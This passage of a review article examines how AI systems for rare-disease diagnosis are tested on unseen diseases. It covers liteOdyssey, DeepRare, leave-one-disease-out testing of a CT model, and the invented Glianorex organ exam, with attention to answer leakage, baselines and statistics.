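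The scoring exaggerates the benefit of searching because the base model has to recall the OMIM number from memory, while a model with database access can look it up. On the unmapped cases, a model judge that accepted synonyms counted 16 of the base model's answers as right, but only nine had the right OMIM number. The full system scored 91 by both methods.

The discrepancy is probably larger in the extension. By the judge's count, the base model got about 200 of the 873 PhenoPacket Store cases right. If its only correct extension answers were the 58 with the right number, it must have got 126 of the 150 remaining cases right, or 84%, which is implausible for a model that scored 35% on LIRICAL. If it scored 35% on those 150, its true score on the extension was about 23%, and up to a third of the improvement from searching there came only from being able to look up a number. Over all the cases,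 searching would still have added very roughly 19 points, more than the last step did.

The last step doesn't isolate the procedure's effect either, because it also replaced raw database access with the team's own tools, including the one that gives more weight to rarer findings. The paper acknowledges that the contributions can't be separated. Testing a version with the tools but without the written procedure would show whether the procedure itself matters.

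### The same text with other models

Nguyen and colleagues gave the unchanged procedure and tools to four other models. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 57.6% on LIRICAL, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 58.6%. The other three, open models of different sizes, each did better with the procedure and tools than without them.

The smallest model, Qwen3.6-35B, uses only 3 billion of its weights at a time. It reached 57.2% on PhenoPacket Store, close to GPT-5.4's 59.6%, but only 40.3% on LIRICAL. It sometimes got stuck in a loop without finishing, and the team then reran it.

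The team concludes from this consistency that the procedure is a portable layer of reasoning. The difference between the collections suggests another reading, that the databases supply most of the answer on PhenoPacket Store. There, a model with little knowledge can nearly match one with much more, and the tools raised the share of cases in which the small model named the right gene first from 8.4% to 60.0%. On LIRICAL, where searching helped GPT-5.4 much less, the quality of the model still made a large difference.

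### Looking up what the model doesn't know

The 150 unmapped cases, which have no Orphanet link, show most clearly that searching can make up for missing knowledge. The team uses the missing link as a proxy for a disease being recently described or poorly indexed. By the judge's scoring, top-1 recall on these cases rose from 10.7% to 60.7%, and top-5 recall from 18.7% to 78.7%.

The lack of a link is a rough stand-in, because a disease can also lack one when the two databases divide a condition differently or when the matching software fails. Selecting diseases by publication date would be more direct. But the base model's low score suggests that it had learned little about these diseases, or at least couldn't connect them with the findings.

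liteOdyssey could still look these diseases up, because every case has an OMIM number as its correct answer and OMIM is one of the databases it searches. The test therefore shows that the model can use an existing description of a disease it learned little about in training. It couldn't do this for a disease that no database or article describes.

### Whether the tools could find the test patients

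All the public test patients appeared in published articles, and liteOdyssey can search for articles. The procedure includes a PubMed search for combinations of unusual findings, with the note that "case reports may describe this exact presentation". If the search returns the abstract of the article on the test patient, the model may only have to copy the diagnosis.

Monarch could leak answers in a less obvious way. The Monarch Initiative, which runs the database, also develops the HPO and hosts PhenoPacket Store. In 2024, Danis and colleagues wrote that the Initiative was updating its process for linking diseases to findings to use patient records in the phenopacket format. If those links now draw on PhenoPacket Store, the tool may compare a test patient with a profile partly based on that same patient. This would help the tool most on diseases with only one or two published patients.

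Nguyen and colleagues describe no check for either problem. Any such leak would inflate liteOdyssey's gain over the base model, which has no tools. A check would be fairly easy to run, because the identifier of each PhenoPacket Store case includes the PubMed number of the source article. Researchers could block that article, remove the links based on it and repeat the test. They could also count how often the model retrieved the source, since liteOdyssey records its tool calls.

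Other teams have made similar checks. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) removed cases too similar to the test patient from its search collection and measured the effect on accuracy. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed only identical cases, which is a weaker safeguard because two datasets can describe the same patient in different words.

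### DeepRare and its bank of solved cases

Zhao and colleagues' DeepRare also uses a general language model to direct searches. It has more than 40 tools, can search the open web, and consults a bank of 67,795 solved cases. Its best version reached 56.0% on LIRICAL (207 of the 370 cases), compared with 217 cases for liteOdyssey. The ten-case difference could easily be due to chance, and the two systems used different base models.

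DeepRare wasn't tested on unseen diseases, because its bank can contain other patients with the same disease. According to Nguyen and colleagues, DeepRare scored 39.5% on LIRICAL without the bank, compared with 51.6% for the full GPT-4o version and 31.1% for GPT-4o alone. If the 39.5% comes from the GPT-4o version, as the results of DeepRare's own component tests do, the bank added about 12 percentage points and the rest of the system about 8.

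In DeepRare's results, the benefit of retrieval also varies with where the patients come from. The table compares the top-1 recall of DeepRare built on DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, with that of DeepSeek-V3 alone.

| Test set | Source | Cases per disease | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepRare | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Published articles | 2.4 | 5.0% | 70.0% | 65.0 points |
| MyGene2 | Shared by patients | 2.5 | 20.8% | 72.6% | 51.8 points |
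| RAMEDIS | Submitted by researchers | 8.4 | 40.1% | 72.6% | 32.5 points |
| LIRICAL | Published articles | 1.5 | 33.2% | 56.0% | 22.7 points |
| Xinhua | Hospital in Shanghai | 3.1 | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.8 points |
| HMS | Clinic in Hannover | 2.3 | 42.1% | 57.0% | 14.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-Rare | Hospital in Boston | 5.3 | 14.6% | 29.2% | 14.6 points |
| DDD | Published research | 1.1 | 34.0% | 43.0% | 9.0 points |

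The gain was about 15 points at the three hospitals and between 23 and 65 points on four of the five public collections. Published patients may be easier to diagnose because authors choose clear cases and describe them well. A search can also find their reports. The exception among the public collections is DDD, which has barely more cases than diseases, so its own records could seldom give the bank a second patient with the same disease.

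Search does not always improve a model's diagnoses. When Zhao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 a simple form of retrieval, its score on LIRICAL fell from 33.2% to 29.5%. Specialists who reviewed 200 of DeepRare's failures attributed 2.5% to factual errors and another 2.5% to misuse of the retrieved evidence. They found that DeepRare had weighed the findings badly in 41% and had chosen a disease that closely resembles the correct one in 38.5%. liteOdyssey's procedure targets these last two errors with rules for weighing findings and a final comparison of the top two candidates.

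### A program without a language model

Many genetics laboratories use Exomiser, a program that compares a patient's findings with known disease profiles. It can also analyse genetic data, but Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) used only its matching of findings in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of 5,213 PhenoPacket Store cases, which covered 378 diseases. The best of seven language models, OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, did so in 23.6%. The right disease was among Exomiser's first ten suggestions in 58.5% of cases and among o1-preview's in 36.8%.

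None of the language models could search, so it is fairer to say that matching against a database beat answering from memory. Some of the paper's authors also helped develop Exomiser. Exomiser's disease profiles may draw on the same publications as the test cases, so the concern about leaks applies here too.

The study also included MedFound, which had done well in its developers' own tests but got 0.1% of the cases right in this one. The study used the version without fine-tuning for diagnosis because the fine-tuned one wasn't available, so the result gives some idea of how much MedFound depends on fine-tuning.

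liteOdyssey's 59.6% on PhenoPacket Store looks far better than Exomiser's 35.5%, but the cases and the scoring differ. Reese and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named the broader disease without the genetic type, which makes their test easier. Their sample also has about 14 cases per disease, so a few diseases with many patients can move the total. Nguyen and colleagues report no Exomiser score on their own cases. Such a score would show how much of liteOdyssey's accuracy needs a language model at all.

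### Patients whom doctors couldn't diagnose

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN) is a US programme for patients who remain undiagnosed after standard tests. Nguyen and colleagues tested liteOdyssey on 515 of its patients, all of whom the network had since diagnosed. They first used 50 of these cases to add steps to the procedure for unusual and incomplete presentations. For privacy reasons, they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.3 running on a secure system.

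| Patients | Measure | Base model | liteOdyssey | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 515 | Top-1 recall | 16.7% | 20.4% | 3.7 points |
| All 515 | Top-5 recall | 25.6% | 31.8% | 6.2 points |
| 465 held out | Top-1 recall | 15.5% | 19.1% | 3.7 points |
| 465 held out | Top-5 recall | 23.7% | 29.9% | 6.2 points |

liteOdyssey ranked the correct diagnosis first for 19 more of the 515 patients than the base model did (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points; p = 0.027, McNemar's test). These figures imply that it was right about roughly 43 patients whom the base model got wrong, and wrong about roughly 24 whom the base model got right. The most common diagnosis, ReNU syndrome, accounts for 25 patients, so a change in how the system handled this one disease could produce much of the gain. The published interval treats patients as independent, and resampling by disease would show whether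 this matters.

At least 91% of the held-out patients had a disease that was new to the UDN stage of development. The 50 development patients had 50 different diagnoses and the 465 held-out patients had 407, but there are only 447 diagnoses in total, so ten must be in both groups. Since 411 of the diagnoses occur in only one patient each, between 10 and 42 held-out patients shared a diagnosis with a development patient. The paper gives no separate score for the patients with new diseases, and some of those diseases may have been among the 43 used to write the original procedure.

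New diseases can't explain why the gain shrank from 33 points to under four. The public test also consisted almost entirely of unseen diseases, and the gain on the 50 UDN development patients was only about two patients, or four points. A low starting score doesn't explain it either, since the base model scored even lower on the unmapped public cases and the gain there was 50 points.

A better explanation is that doctors have already tried to diagnose the patients who reach the network, so those whose findings fit a known profile have mostly been filtered out. Tools that match findings against profiles are less useful for the patients who remain. The records may also be less complete than the curated lists in the public collections.

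The other plausible explanation is that the gains on public cases were inflated because the tools could find the articles describing the test patients. UDN records are private, so a search is much less likely to return the case itself, although the network publishes some of its cases. DeepRare's smaller gains in hospitals fit both explanations. Rerunning the public test with the source articles blocked would help distinguish them. The switch to GPT-5.3 probably matters less, because even a far smaller model gained a lot from the procedure and tools on the public cases.

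Physicians who didn't know which system had produced each answer confirmed that the UDN gain was real but small. They scored both systems on 120 patients, and the team weighted the results to represent all 515. The exact diagnosis was in liteOdyssey's list for 31.8% of patients and in the base model's list for 26.6%.

These are the figures to compare with an earlier study by some of the same researchers, where a model also got credit if the exact diagnosis was anywhere in its list. In *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025) gave two models the clinical summaries of 90 UDN patients from Vanderbilt. GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis for 13.3% of patients (95% confidence interval 7.8% to 21.9%) and the small model Llama 3.1 8B for 10.0% (5.4% to 17.9%). The network's own doctors had reached the diagnosis by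 clinical review for only five patients (5.6%).

The two studies used different patients and gave the models different information, so their results are only loosely comparable. The gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3 without any help (13.3% to 26.6%) was more than twice the gain from GPT-5.3 to liteOdyssey (26.6% to 31.8%). For these patients, the newer base model seems to have improved results more than the procedure and tools did.

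## Diagnosis by Composition: withholding one disease at a time from a model that links scans to text

ConfiDx's score on unseen diseases depended partly on which six of its 18 diseases the team withheld. A team that can retrain its model several times can avoid that choice by withholding each disease in turn. Hou and colleagues did this in November 2026 with six liver diseases. Their model, Diagnosis by Composition (DbC), reads computed tomography (CT) scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. It can't read a patient's notes, but it relies on text to recognise a disease when it hasn't been trained on scans of it.

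### Leave-one-disease-out testing

The procedure repeats four steps for each disease:

1. Remove every scan that shows the disease from the training and validation data, even if the scan also shows other diseases.
2. Train a new model on the remaining scans, from the same starting point and with the same settings.
3. Test it on scans that show the disease, mixed with test scans that don't.
4. Record the score for this disease, put its scans back and go on to the next one.

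Withholding each of six diseases in turn produces six models, each with its own score. Researchers should publish all six scores, because an average can hide a disease on which the model fails.

If the team also trains one model on every disease, it can compare the scores for each disease with and without training on it, instead of comparing that disease with others that may be easier. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Pre-Training for 3D Zero-Shot Lesion Segmentation*, used a single split for their scan model Malenia, training on six lesion types and testing on six others. The training types included kidney cysts and gallstones, and the test types included liver cysts and kidney stones. Another split might have left the test types without such similar types in training.

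Withholding one disease at a time requires a separate training run for each disease and each model. Hou's team needed 36 runs to train DbC, a reduced version of it and four other models this way. ConfiDx, with 18 diseases and four base models, would have needed 72 fine-tuning runs instead of four. The full procedure is impractical for the thousands of diseases in RareArena, but researchers could divide the diseases at random into ten groups and withhold one group per run.

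LODO usually stands for leaving out one disease at a time, but *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on language models, uses it for leaving out one dataset at a time. That tests a model on data from a new source, which may contain only categories the model saw in training.

### How text stands in for labelled scans

DbC divides each scan into about 110,000 small blocks. An image network turns each block into a list of 512 numbers. A text network called BiomedCLIP, which had already trained on 15 million biomedical images and captions, turns a phrase into another such list. Training adjusts the model until blocks that show low density, for example, have a list pointing in nearly the same direction as the list for "low density". The score of a phrase at a block is

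a = σ(s × cos(v, t) + b)

where v is the block's list and t is the phrase's list after a small trainable adjustment. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way, s and b are numbers that training sets for each phrase, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

The text network can produce a list for any phrase, so the model can score phrases that were never used to label a training scan. Those scores are useful only if phrases with similar lists describe things that look similar.

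Researchers call this zero-shot recognition, but some zero-shot tests use diseases the model saw in training. In *Disease-Centric Vision-Language Pretraining with Hybrid Visual Encoding for 3D Computed Tomography*, Shi, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a chest-scan model with disease labels and built its test prompts from training reports on the same diseases. They called this standard test zero-shot, then added a stricter one using a set of diseases withheld from training.

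### Disease names against component findings

The most direct way to use text is to match scans with disease names. Hou's team built a comparison model, Disease-VL, that does this with the same image network, scans and training settings as DbC. When the team withholds a disease, Disease-VL has to match blocks with a name that was absent from its training data, and a name gives little information about what the disease looks like.

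DbC instead matches blocks with 40 findings, visible features such as a blurred margin. Radiologists used published guidelines to list the two to five findings that define each disease. DbC never trains on disease names, and it needs only a new list of findings to diagnose a new disease.

For hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver, the list has four findings:

- The lesion is darker than the surrounding liver before the contrast dye arrives.
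- It turns brighter than the liver when the dye comes in through the arteries, and not only at its rim.
- Its inner part then becomes darker than the liver again, which radiologists call washout.
- A bright capsule surrounds it.

DbC combines the four scores at each block with a soft minimum, a weighted average in which the lowest score counts most:

S = Σ a × exp(−10a) / Σ exp(−10a)

Suppose the four findings score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their average is 0.75 and their soft minimum is 0.65. If the score for the last finding, the capsule, drops to 0.2, the average falls only to 0.65, but the soft minimum falls to 0.21, so one missing finding is enough to reject the diagnosis. This matters because focal nodular hyperplasia, a benign growth, shares the first two findings with hepatocellular carcinoma, and only washout and the capsule separate them on this list. The highest block score becomes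 the score for the whole scan.

### Results for the six withheld diseases

The team had 15,609 scans from one institution and assigned 12,487 of them to training. It compared DbC with Disease-VL and with three published models, SegVol, SAT and VoxTell, which outline whatever a text prompt names. It fine-tuned those three on the same scans.

The Dice score measures localization as twice the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, divided by their combined size, so 1 is a perfect match. The AUROC measures detection as the chance that a random scan with the disease scores higher than a random scan without it, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows DbC's scores with 95% intervals, next to the best score of any comparison model.

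| Withheld disease | DbC, Dice | Best other | DbC, AUROC | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatocellular carcinoma | 0.376 (0.328–0.423) | 0.249 | 0.834 (0.817–0.851) | 0.811 |
| Bile duct cancer inside the liver | 0.394 (0.358–0.433) | 0.347 | 0.932 (0.920–0.944) | 0.870 |
| Metastasis (spread from another organ) | 0.165 (0.143–0.192) | 0.147 | 0.846 (0.828–0.862) | 0.828 |
| Haemangioma (benign, of blood vessels) | 0.332 (0.315–0.351) | 0.241 | 0.839 (0.823–0.855) | 0.807 |
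| Focal nodular hyperplasia | 0.265 (0.182–0.375) | 0.150 | 0.801 (0.764–0.837) | 0.796 |
| Cyst | 0.059 (0.053–0.065) | 0.032 | 0.809 (0.793–0.825) | 0.803 |

DbC located all six diseases significantly better than every other model. It also had the highest detection score on all six, and its lead was significant for all but focal nodular hyperplasia and cyst. The tests used a paired bootstrap over patients with 2,000 resamples. Disease-VL had higher average precision than DbC for hepatocellular carcinoma, haemangioma and cyst. Average precision depends more on the highest-ranked scans than the detection score does.

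The intervals don't account for variation between training runs. With all six diseases in training, the run in the main comparison had an average AUROC of 0.931, while the average over three runs was 0.918. DbC's lead on metastasis is only 0.018, so it could plausibly disappear in a second run.

More seriously, a model could score well here without telling the diseases apart. The cases without the disease come from 1,563 test scans, 1,030 of which show no lesion. A model that detected every lesion but could not identify the disease would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The Dice score doesn't show whether a model can tell diseases apart either, because it covers only lesions of the withheld disease and ignores false outlines elsewhere. It also depends heavily on lesion size, which probably explains much of the low score for cysts, by far the smallest lesions.

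Part of DbC's lead in detection comes from being given the findings at test time. When the team added each disease's findings to the other models' prompts, without retraining the models, SAT's AUROC on haemangioma rose from 0.714 to 0.837, almost level with DbC's. Against these prompted models, DbC's lead in detection was significant on three diseases instead of four, though DbC still located all six better.

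### The gap on the same outside patients

A public collection of 482 scans from elsewhere is a better test of whether the model can tell diseases apart, because every scan shows one of four liver diseases. The table gives the AUROC that Hou and colleagues measured on these scans for each disease when it was included in training (seen) and when it was withheld (unseen).

| Disease | Scans | DbC, seen | DbC, unseen | DbC, gap | Disease-VL, gap |
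|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatocellular carcinoma | 91 | 0.658 | 0.581 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Bile duct cancer | 81 | 0.757 | 0.666 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| Metastasis | 216 | 0.596 | 0.676 | −0.080 | 0.000 |
| Haemangioma | 94 | 0.962 | 0.635 | 0.327 | 0.343 |
| Average | – | 0.743 | 0.639 | 0.104 | 0.123 |

Scores on unseen diseases are much lower than those in the main test, though still better than guessing. The new data source and the harder task of telling one lesion from another each explain part of the gap.

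Haemangioma accounts for most of the average gap, which would be about 0.03 without it. For metastasis, the model did better when it had trained on no metastases. Chance differences between patients probably don't explain all of that improvement, but each score comes from a single training run. DbC also outlined metastases less accurately when it had trained without them (a Dice score of 0.127 against 0.255).

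DbC beat Disease-VL on average in both conditions, but the gap between conditions was similar for the two models. Training on findings seems to have made the model better overall without making it much less dependent on having seen the disease.

### Findings that lose their labels too

Every scan with a disease is also labeled with that disease's findings. Withholding hepatocellular carcinoma removes most of the labels for washout and capsule, because none of the other five diseases requires those findings. Withholding any other disease removes most of the labels for two of its findings, except for cyst, where it affects four of five. A few labels remain where a radiologist's report mentions the finding in another lesion, but reports mention only 1.2 findings per lesion on average.

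The soft minimum makes this more serious because it gives the lowest score the most influence on the diagnosis. DbC treats every block without a label for a finding as an example of its absence, so a finding with hardly any labels will tend to score low everywhere.

The reduced version of DbC trained without those remaining labels, using only the findings that the lists require. With hepatocellular carcinoma withheld, it therefore had no example of washout or a capsule. Its AUROC was still 0.813, against 0.834 for the full model and 0.691 for Disease-VL. Across the six diseases, the reduced version scored 0.01 to 0.04 below the full model. Similarity between phrases may have given the unlabelled findings useful scores, but weak responses to any lesion would also be enough to produce an AUROC of this size.

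So a withheld disease is absent from the scans and disease labels, and partly absent from the finding labels. A new disease made up entirely of well-labelled findings might be easier to diagnose. In other respects the test is less strict than it sounds, because BiomedCLIP's training captions very likely mention all six diseases, and the radiologists chose the 40 findings with all six in mind.

To avoid that last problem, the team tested DbC on two rare diseases from another institution, liver abscess and hepatoblastoma (a childhood cancer), which had not influenced the choice of findings. DbC scored 0.890 for abscess and 0.829 for hepatoblastoma, compared with 0.830 and 0.662 for the best comparison models. The hepatoblastoma result is more convincing because, in that collection, a model that only detected lesions would score about 0.87 for abscess but 0.70 for hepatoblastoma, if all the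 other scans served as negatives.

### Facial traits in seen and unseen disorders

Training on components also gave uneven results in a study of faces. *Hierarchical Classification via Cascading Feature Elimination* (Hellmann, Hustinx and colleagues, 2026) introduced FaceMesh2HPO, which turns a photograph into a mesh of 478 points and uses 107 small models to predict HPO facial traits, such as a short nose, rather than a disorder. The team trained it on 1,230 photographs of people with ten genetic disorders, then tested it on 75 photographs covering 17 disorders, most of which were absent from the training set.

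The team reports how far the F1 score for each disorder's traits fell between validation and this test.

| Fall in F1 | Seen disorders | Unseen disorders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | Williams-Beuren, Cornelia de Lange | Seckel (improved), Sotos, HPMRS |
| 0.09 to 0.16 | Coffin-Siris, KBG, Noonan, Ogden | Opitz GBBB, Ohdo, susceptibility to autism |
| 0.20 to 0.35 | none | Mowat-Wilson, Nicolaides-Baraitser, Floating-Harbor, White-Sutton, FBXW7 |

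HPMRS, a disorder with raised levels of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, counts as unseen here because it isn't one of the ten training disorders. Hellmann and colleagues list it as untrained but count it as seen in their results.

Accuracy on six of the 11 unseen disorders thus fell no further than on the seen ones, while accuracy on the other five fell more than on any seen disorder. A single average for the unseen group would have hidden this split. Most unseen disorders had only four or five photographs and Seckel syndrome had two, so their exact order is unreliable. Even the seen disorders lost accuracy, possibly because the experts who labelled the test photographs followed different rules from those who labelled the training set. Accuracy generally fell less for broad traits, such as any abnormality of the nose, than for specific ones.

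### From scans to notes

The size of these gaps is weak evidence about language models. An imaging model has to learn what washout looks like, and withholding scans removes most of its chances to learn it. A clinical note already names the finding, and a language model's pretraining text very likely covers the disease, so withholding the disease from fine-tuning removes much less.

The test procedure and the comparison between DbC and Disease-VL can both be reused directly. The comparison is the kind of control that ConfiDx's training on diagnostic criteria lacked.

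For use on doctors' notes, the soft minimum would need to treat an unmentioned finding as unknown rather than absent. It requires every finding, and doctors leave many out of their notes, so it would otherwise reject a patient whenever the doctor hadn't written one down.

In *LLaVA-RadZ*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) used chest X-rays and their reports to fine-tune two older language models that accept images. Accuracy fell on some test sets, which the team attributes to the models learning the wording of the reports more than the signs of disease.

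Withholding a disease from pretraining is even harder for text. *TEDDY* (2025), a family of models of gene activity in single cells, could leave donors with any of five diseases out of pretraining because each cell's record includes the donor's diagnosis. General text has no such labels, so developers would have to find every passage about a disease, under all of its names.

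## The Glianorex: exam questions about an organ that does not exist

Researchers can be sure that a disease is absent from a model's pretraining text if they invent it after the training. In June 2024, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium invented an organ for this purpose. The Glianorex is a gland in the chest that supposedly regulates emotions, and it has its own hormones and diseases. *Multiple Choice Questions and Large Languages Models* (2024) reports how models did on exam questions about it. They got about 67% right on average, compared with 25% for guessing, although they had seen no text about the organ in pretraining or fine-tuning.

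### Writing the textbook and the exam

The team repeated the test on a larger scale in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025), published at the language-technology conference ACL. It built the exam in four steps:

1. A physician wrote a short overview of the gland, covering its discovery, anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic techniques.
2. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the overview into a textbook of about 35,000 words, one subsection at a time.
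3. Each model wrote questions from its own textbook, with four options and one correct answer. The prompt asked for very complicated questions that take several steps of reasoning.
4. The same models translated the books and questions into French.

This gave 264 questions by GPT-4 Turbo and 224 by Claude in each language. The questions copy the format of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which American doctors must pass. Two physicians who had recently taken at least one part of that exam rated the English of 100 questions at 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7. The paper treats these ratings as a sign of exam-level quality, but they measure how well the questions read, and a well-written question can still give away its answer.

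The team then tested 12 general models and two medical ones, all without the textbooks.

### Scores in English and French

The 14 models averaged 63.8%. The table shows some of the results. Each model's score is calculated from its separate scores on the two sets of questions.

| Test-taker | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B, a small general model | 57% | 53% |
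| Internist.ai, Mistral-7B with medical training | 63% | 60% |
| Meerkat, Mistral-7B with medical training | 62% | 49% |
| Average of 14 models | 65.7% | 61.8% |
| Two physicians, 100 questions | 27% each | – |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

These models date from May 2024 or earlier, so the scores describe that generation. They are far above what guessing would produce. The physicians' 27% has a Wilson interval of 19% to 36%, which includes the score expected from guessing but is far below the models' average.

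Medical training raised both medical models' English scores by five or six points, though it can't have taught them anything about the Glianorex. Meerkat had trained only on multiple-choice questions, and Internist.ai on general text, medical textbooks and multiple-choice questions, so both had practised taking medical exams. According to the paper, the improvement disappeared in French, but its detailed results show this only for Meerkat, which scored about four points below its base model. Internist.ai scored about seven points above its base model. With 488 questions per language, the unpaired margin of error on each of these changes is about six points, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

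The result matters for every test that scores a model by its gain over the base model. If fine-tuning can add five points on questions about an organ that does not exist, a five-point gain on an unseen disease may have the same cause.

The French scores were four points lower than the English ones. Missing knowledge can't explain the difference, because the facts were absent from the models' training data in both languages. The models may have processed French less well, or translation may have made some of the clues in the wording less clear.

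### Working out an answer without knowing the subject

One of the published sample questions describes a 45-year-old night-shift worker who is in hospital after severe mood swings and tremors. He gets little exercise, eats processed food low in micronutrients, drinks alcohol and has a family history of Emotional Intensity Disease, one of the invented illnesses. The question asks for the best combination of tests and treatment. In shortened form, the options are:

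- **A:** biochemical markers, a diet rich in Omega-stabilin, no alcohol, and a CSRS evaluation
- **B:** protein levels, biochemical markers and surgery
- **C:** biochemical markers, Nutrilyte Complex supplements, an exercise plan, no alcohol, help with his body clock, and stress management
- **D:** biochemical markers, an examination of the gut, and a Neurexin transplant

A reader can find the correct answer, C, without knowing what any of the invented words mean. It offers supplements for the poor diet, exercise for the inactivity, and help with the body clock for the night shifts. Option A deals only with the diet and the alcohol. Surgery and a transplant are drastic for a patient with so many habits to correct.

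A test-taker can narrow the choice from the options alone. All four include biochemical markers, but only A and C include advice to stop drinking. Question writers often make wrong answers by altering the right one, so an option that shares several parts with the others is more likely to be correct. Guessing between A and C therefore doubles the chance of being right compared with guessing among all four.

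A French sample question shows how word parts can help test-takers find the answer. A patient has disturbed sleep and a raised level of a hormone called Somnolabilin, and the test-taker must choose the hormone responsible. The name contains the Latin root for sleep, and the abnormal level is a second clue. The correct option is Somnolabilin, paired with a drug that acts on its production, as a doctor might prescribe for a real hormone.

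Other questions are much harder to guess. One is about how the gland's blood supply affects its hormones, and the options name different arteries, with little to help someone who hasn't read the textbook choose between them.

Griot and colleagues tested how much the options alone contribute by removing the question text and giving DeepSeek-V3-0324, a general model from March 2025, only the four options. It scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% on the full questions. Guessing would score 25%, so the options alone accounted for 21.5 of the 45 points by which the model beat guessing on the full questions. The remaining points required the question, and presumably came mostly from the kind of matching that leads to option C above. The model doesn't seem to have relied on the length of the options, since the ones it chose weren't significantly longer or shorter than the others.

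Asking the model to reason step by step barely changed its score (70.3%), but the written reasoning shows it using exam technique. The model defended one option as "resembling how hypothetical disorders are framed in exams". Elsewhere it applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to an invented one, which sometimes led to the right answer. It also made up facts. In one question it claimed that a fictional scan was the best way to confirm a fictional disease, and it got that question wrong. Since the score was almost the same without written reasoning, some of these explanations may only justify choices the model would have made anyway.

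A third possible advantage is that language models wrote the questions, and similar models may have the same writing patterns. A rough check of the published scores shows no sign that models do better on questions written by a model from their own family. On the English questions, the three OpenAI models scored 2.3 points higher on GPT-4 Turbo's set than on Claude's, but the other 11 models also scored 2.4 points higher on it. GPT-4 Turbo itself scored 65% on its own questions and 69% on Claude's. All the models could still benefit from a style common to language models, and finding out would require a set of questions written by people.

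### A no-knowledge baseline for unseen diseases

If a model scores 64% on questions about an organ that doesn't exist, a similar score on an unseen disease is no evidence of diagnostic reasoning. A no-knowledge baseline is the score a model can reach on the same kind of test without knowing anything about the disease. It is a better comparison than guessing, which is the usual one and makes models look better than they are.

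The choice of baseline changes the result a lot. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and scores g on the rest. Its accuracy a is then k + (1 − k)g, which gives

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

If a model scores 80% on questions about unseen diseases, a baseline of 25% implies that it can answer 73% of them without guessing. A baseline of 64% implies 44%. The Glianorex score can't be used directly as the baseline for other exams, because some questions contain more clues than others. Researchers should measure the baseline on their own test, for instance by removing the question text or replacing the disease and its distinctive findings with invented ones.

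Open-ended questions remove the clues that answer options provide. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) asked a small model with 1.5 billion weights direct questions about invented events, and the model got 1.45% right. After fine-tuning on half of the questions, it got 51.6% right, so the questions were answerable once the model had the facts. The events weren't medical and the model was weaker than most in the Glianorex test, but a starting score near zero leaves far fewer correct answers to explain.

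ConfiDx, RareDxR1 and liteOdyssey had to name the disease themselves, so their scores on unseen diseases don't have this weakness. The scores can still mislead in other ways. For example, a model may do well by naming the most common disease every time, and researchers can check for this by scoring a program that does the same.

To get free-text diagnoses of an invented disease, researchers would have to put the relevant textbook page in the prompt, because no model can come up with the name "Glianorexiditis" without having read it. This would test whether the model can apply an unfamiliar description to a patient, which is closer to the ability a hospital needs for a newly described disease than anything the original exam measures.

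### Changing the answer options

Real exam questions can also show how much a score depends on the answer options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. The patient and the disease stayed the same, so a model that had worked out the diagnosis should have detected that it was missing from the list.

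All six models did worse on the altered questions. The table shows the two that lost least and the one that lost most.

| Model | Original, correct of 68 | Altered, correct of 68 | Fall in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 (2.7 to 18.9) |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 (10.8 to 29.7) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 (27.0 to 51.4) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each answered between 18 and 25 fewer questions correctly after the change, though the article's text and table disagree about the number for each model. The confidence intervals are also flawed, because every published limit is a multiple of 1/74, as it would be if the bootstrap had used 74 questions instead of 68. The large drops would still be significant despite an error of that size. DeepSeek-R1's drop of six questions is less certain, because it is significant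 by McNemar's test only if the model correctly answered at most one question that it had got wrong before the change.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar answer patterns. That probably explains part of the drop in scores, but "none of the other answers" is seldom right in exams, and a model may have learned to avoid it. Such a habit would lower the score even when the model can identify the diagnosis. Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, which suggests that checking each option helps.

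*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), which covers 61 models, found that even reordering the answer options affected results, especially for smaller models and Grok 4. Larger models generally do better on altered questions, but they still often fail when no option is correct.

### Newer models and "I don't know"

Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) reused 100 Glianorex questions in MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 questions introduced in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. Every question in the set has two added options, "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". For the Glianorex questions, the answer scored as correct is "I don't know or cannot answer".

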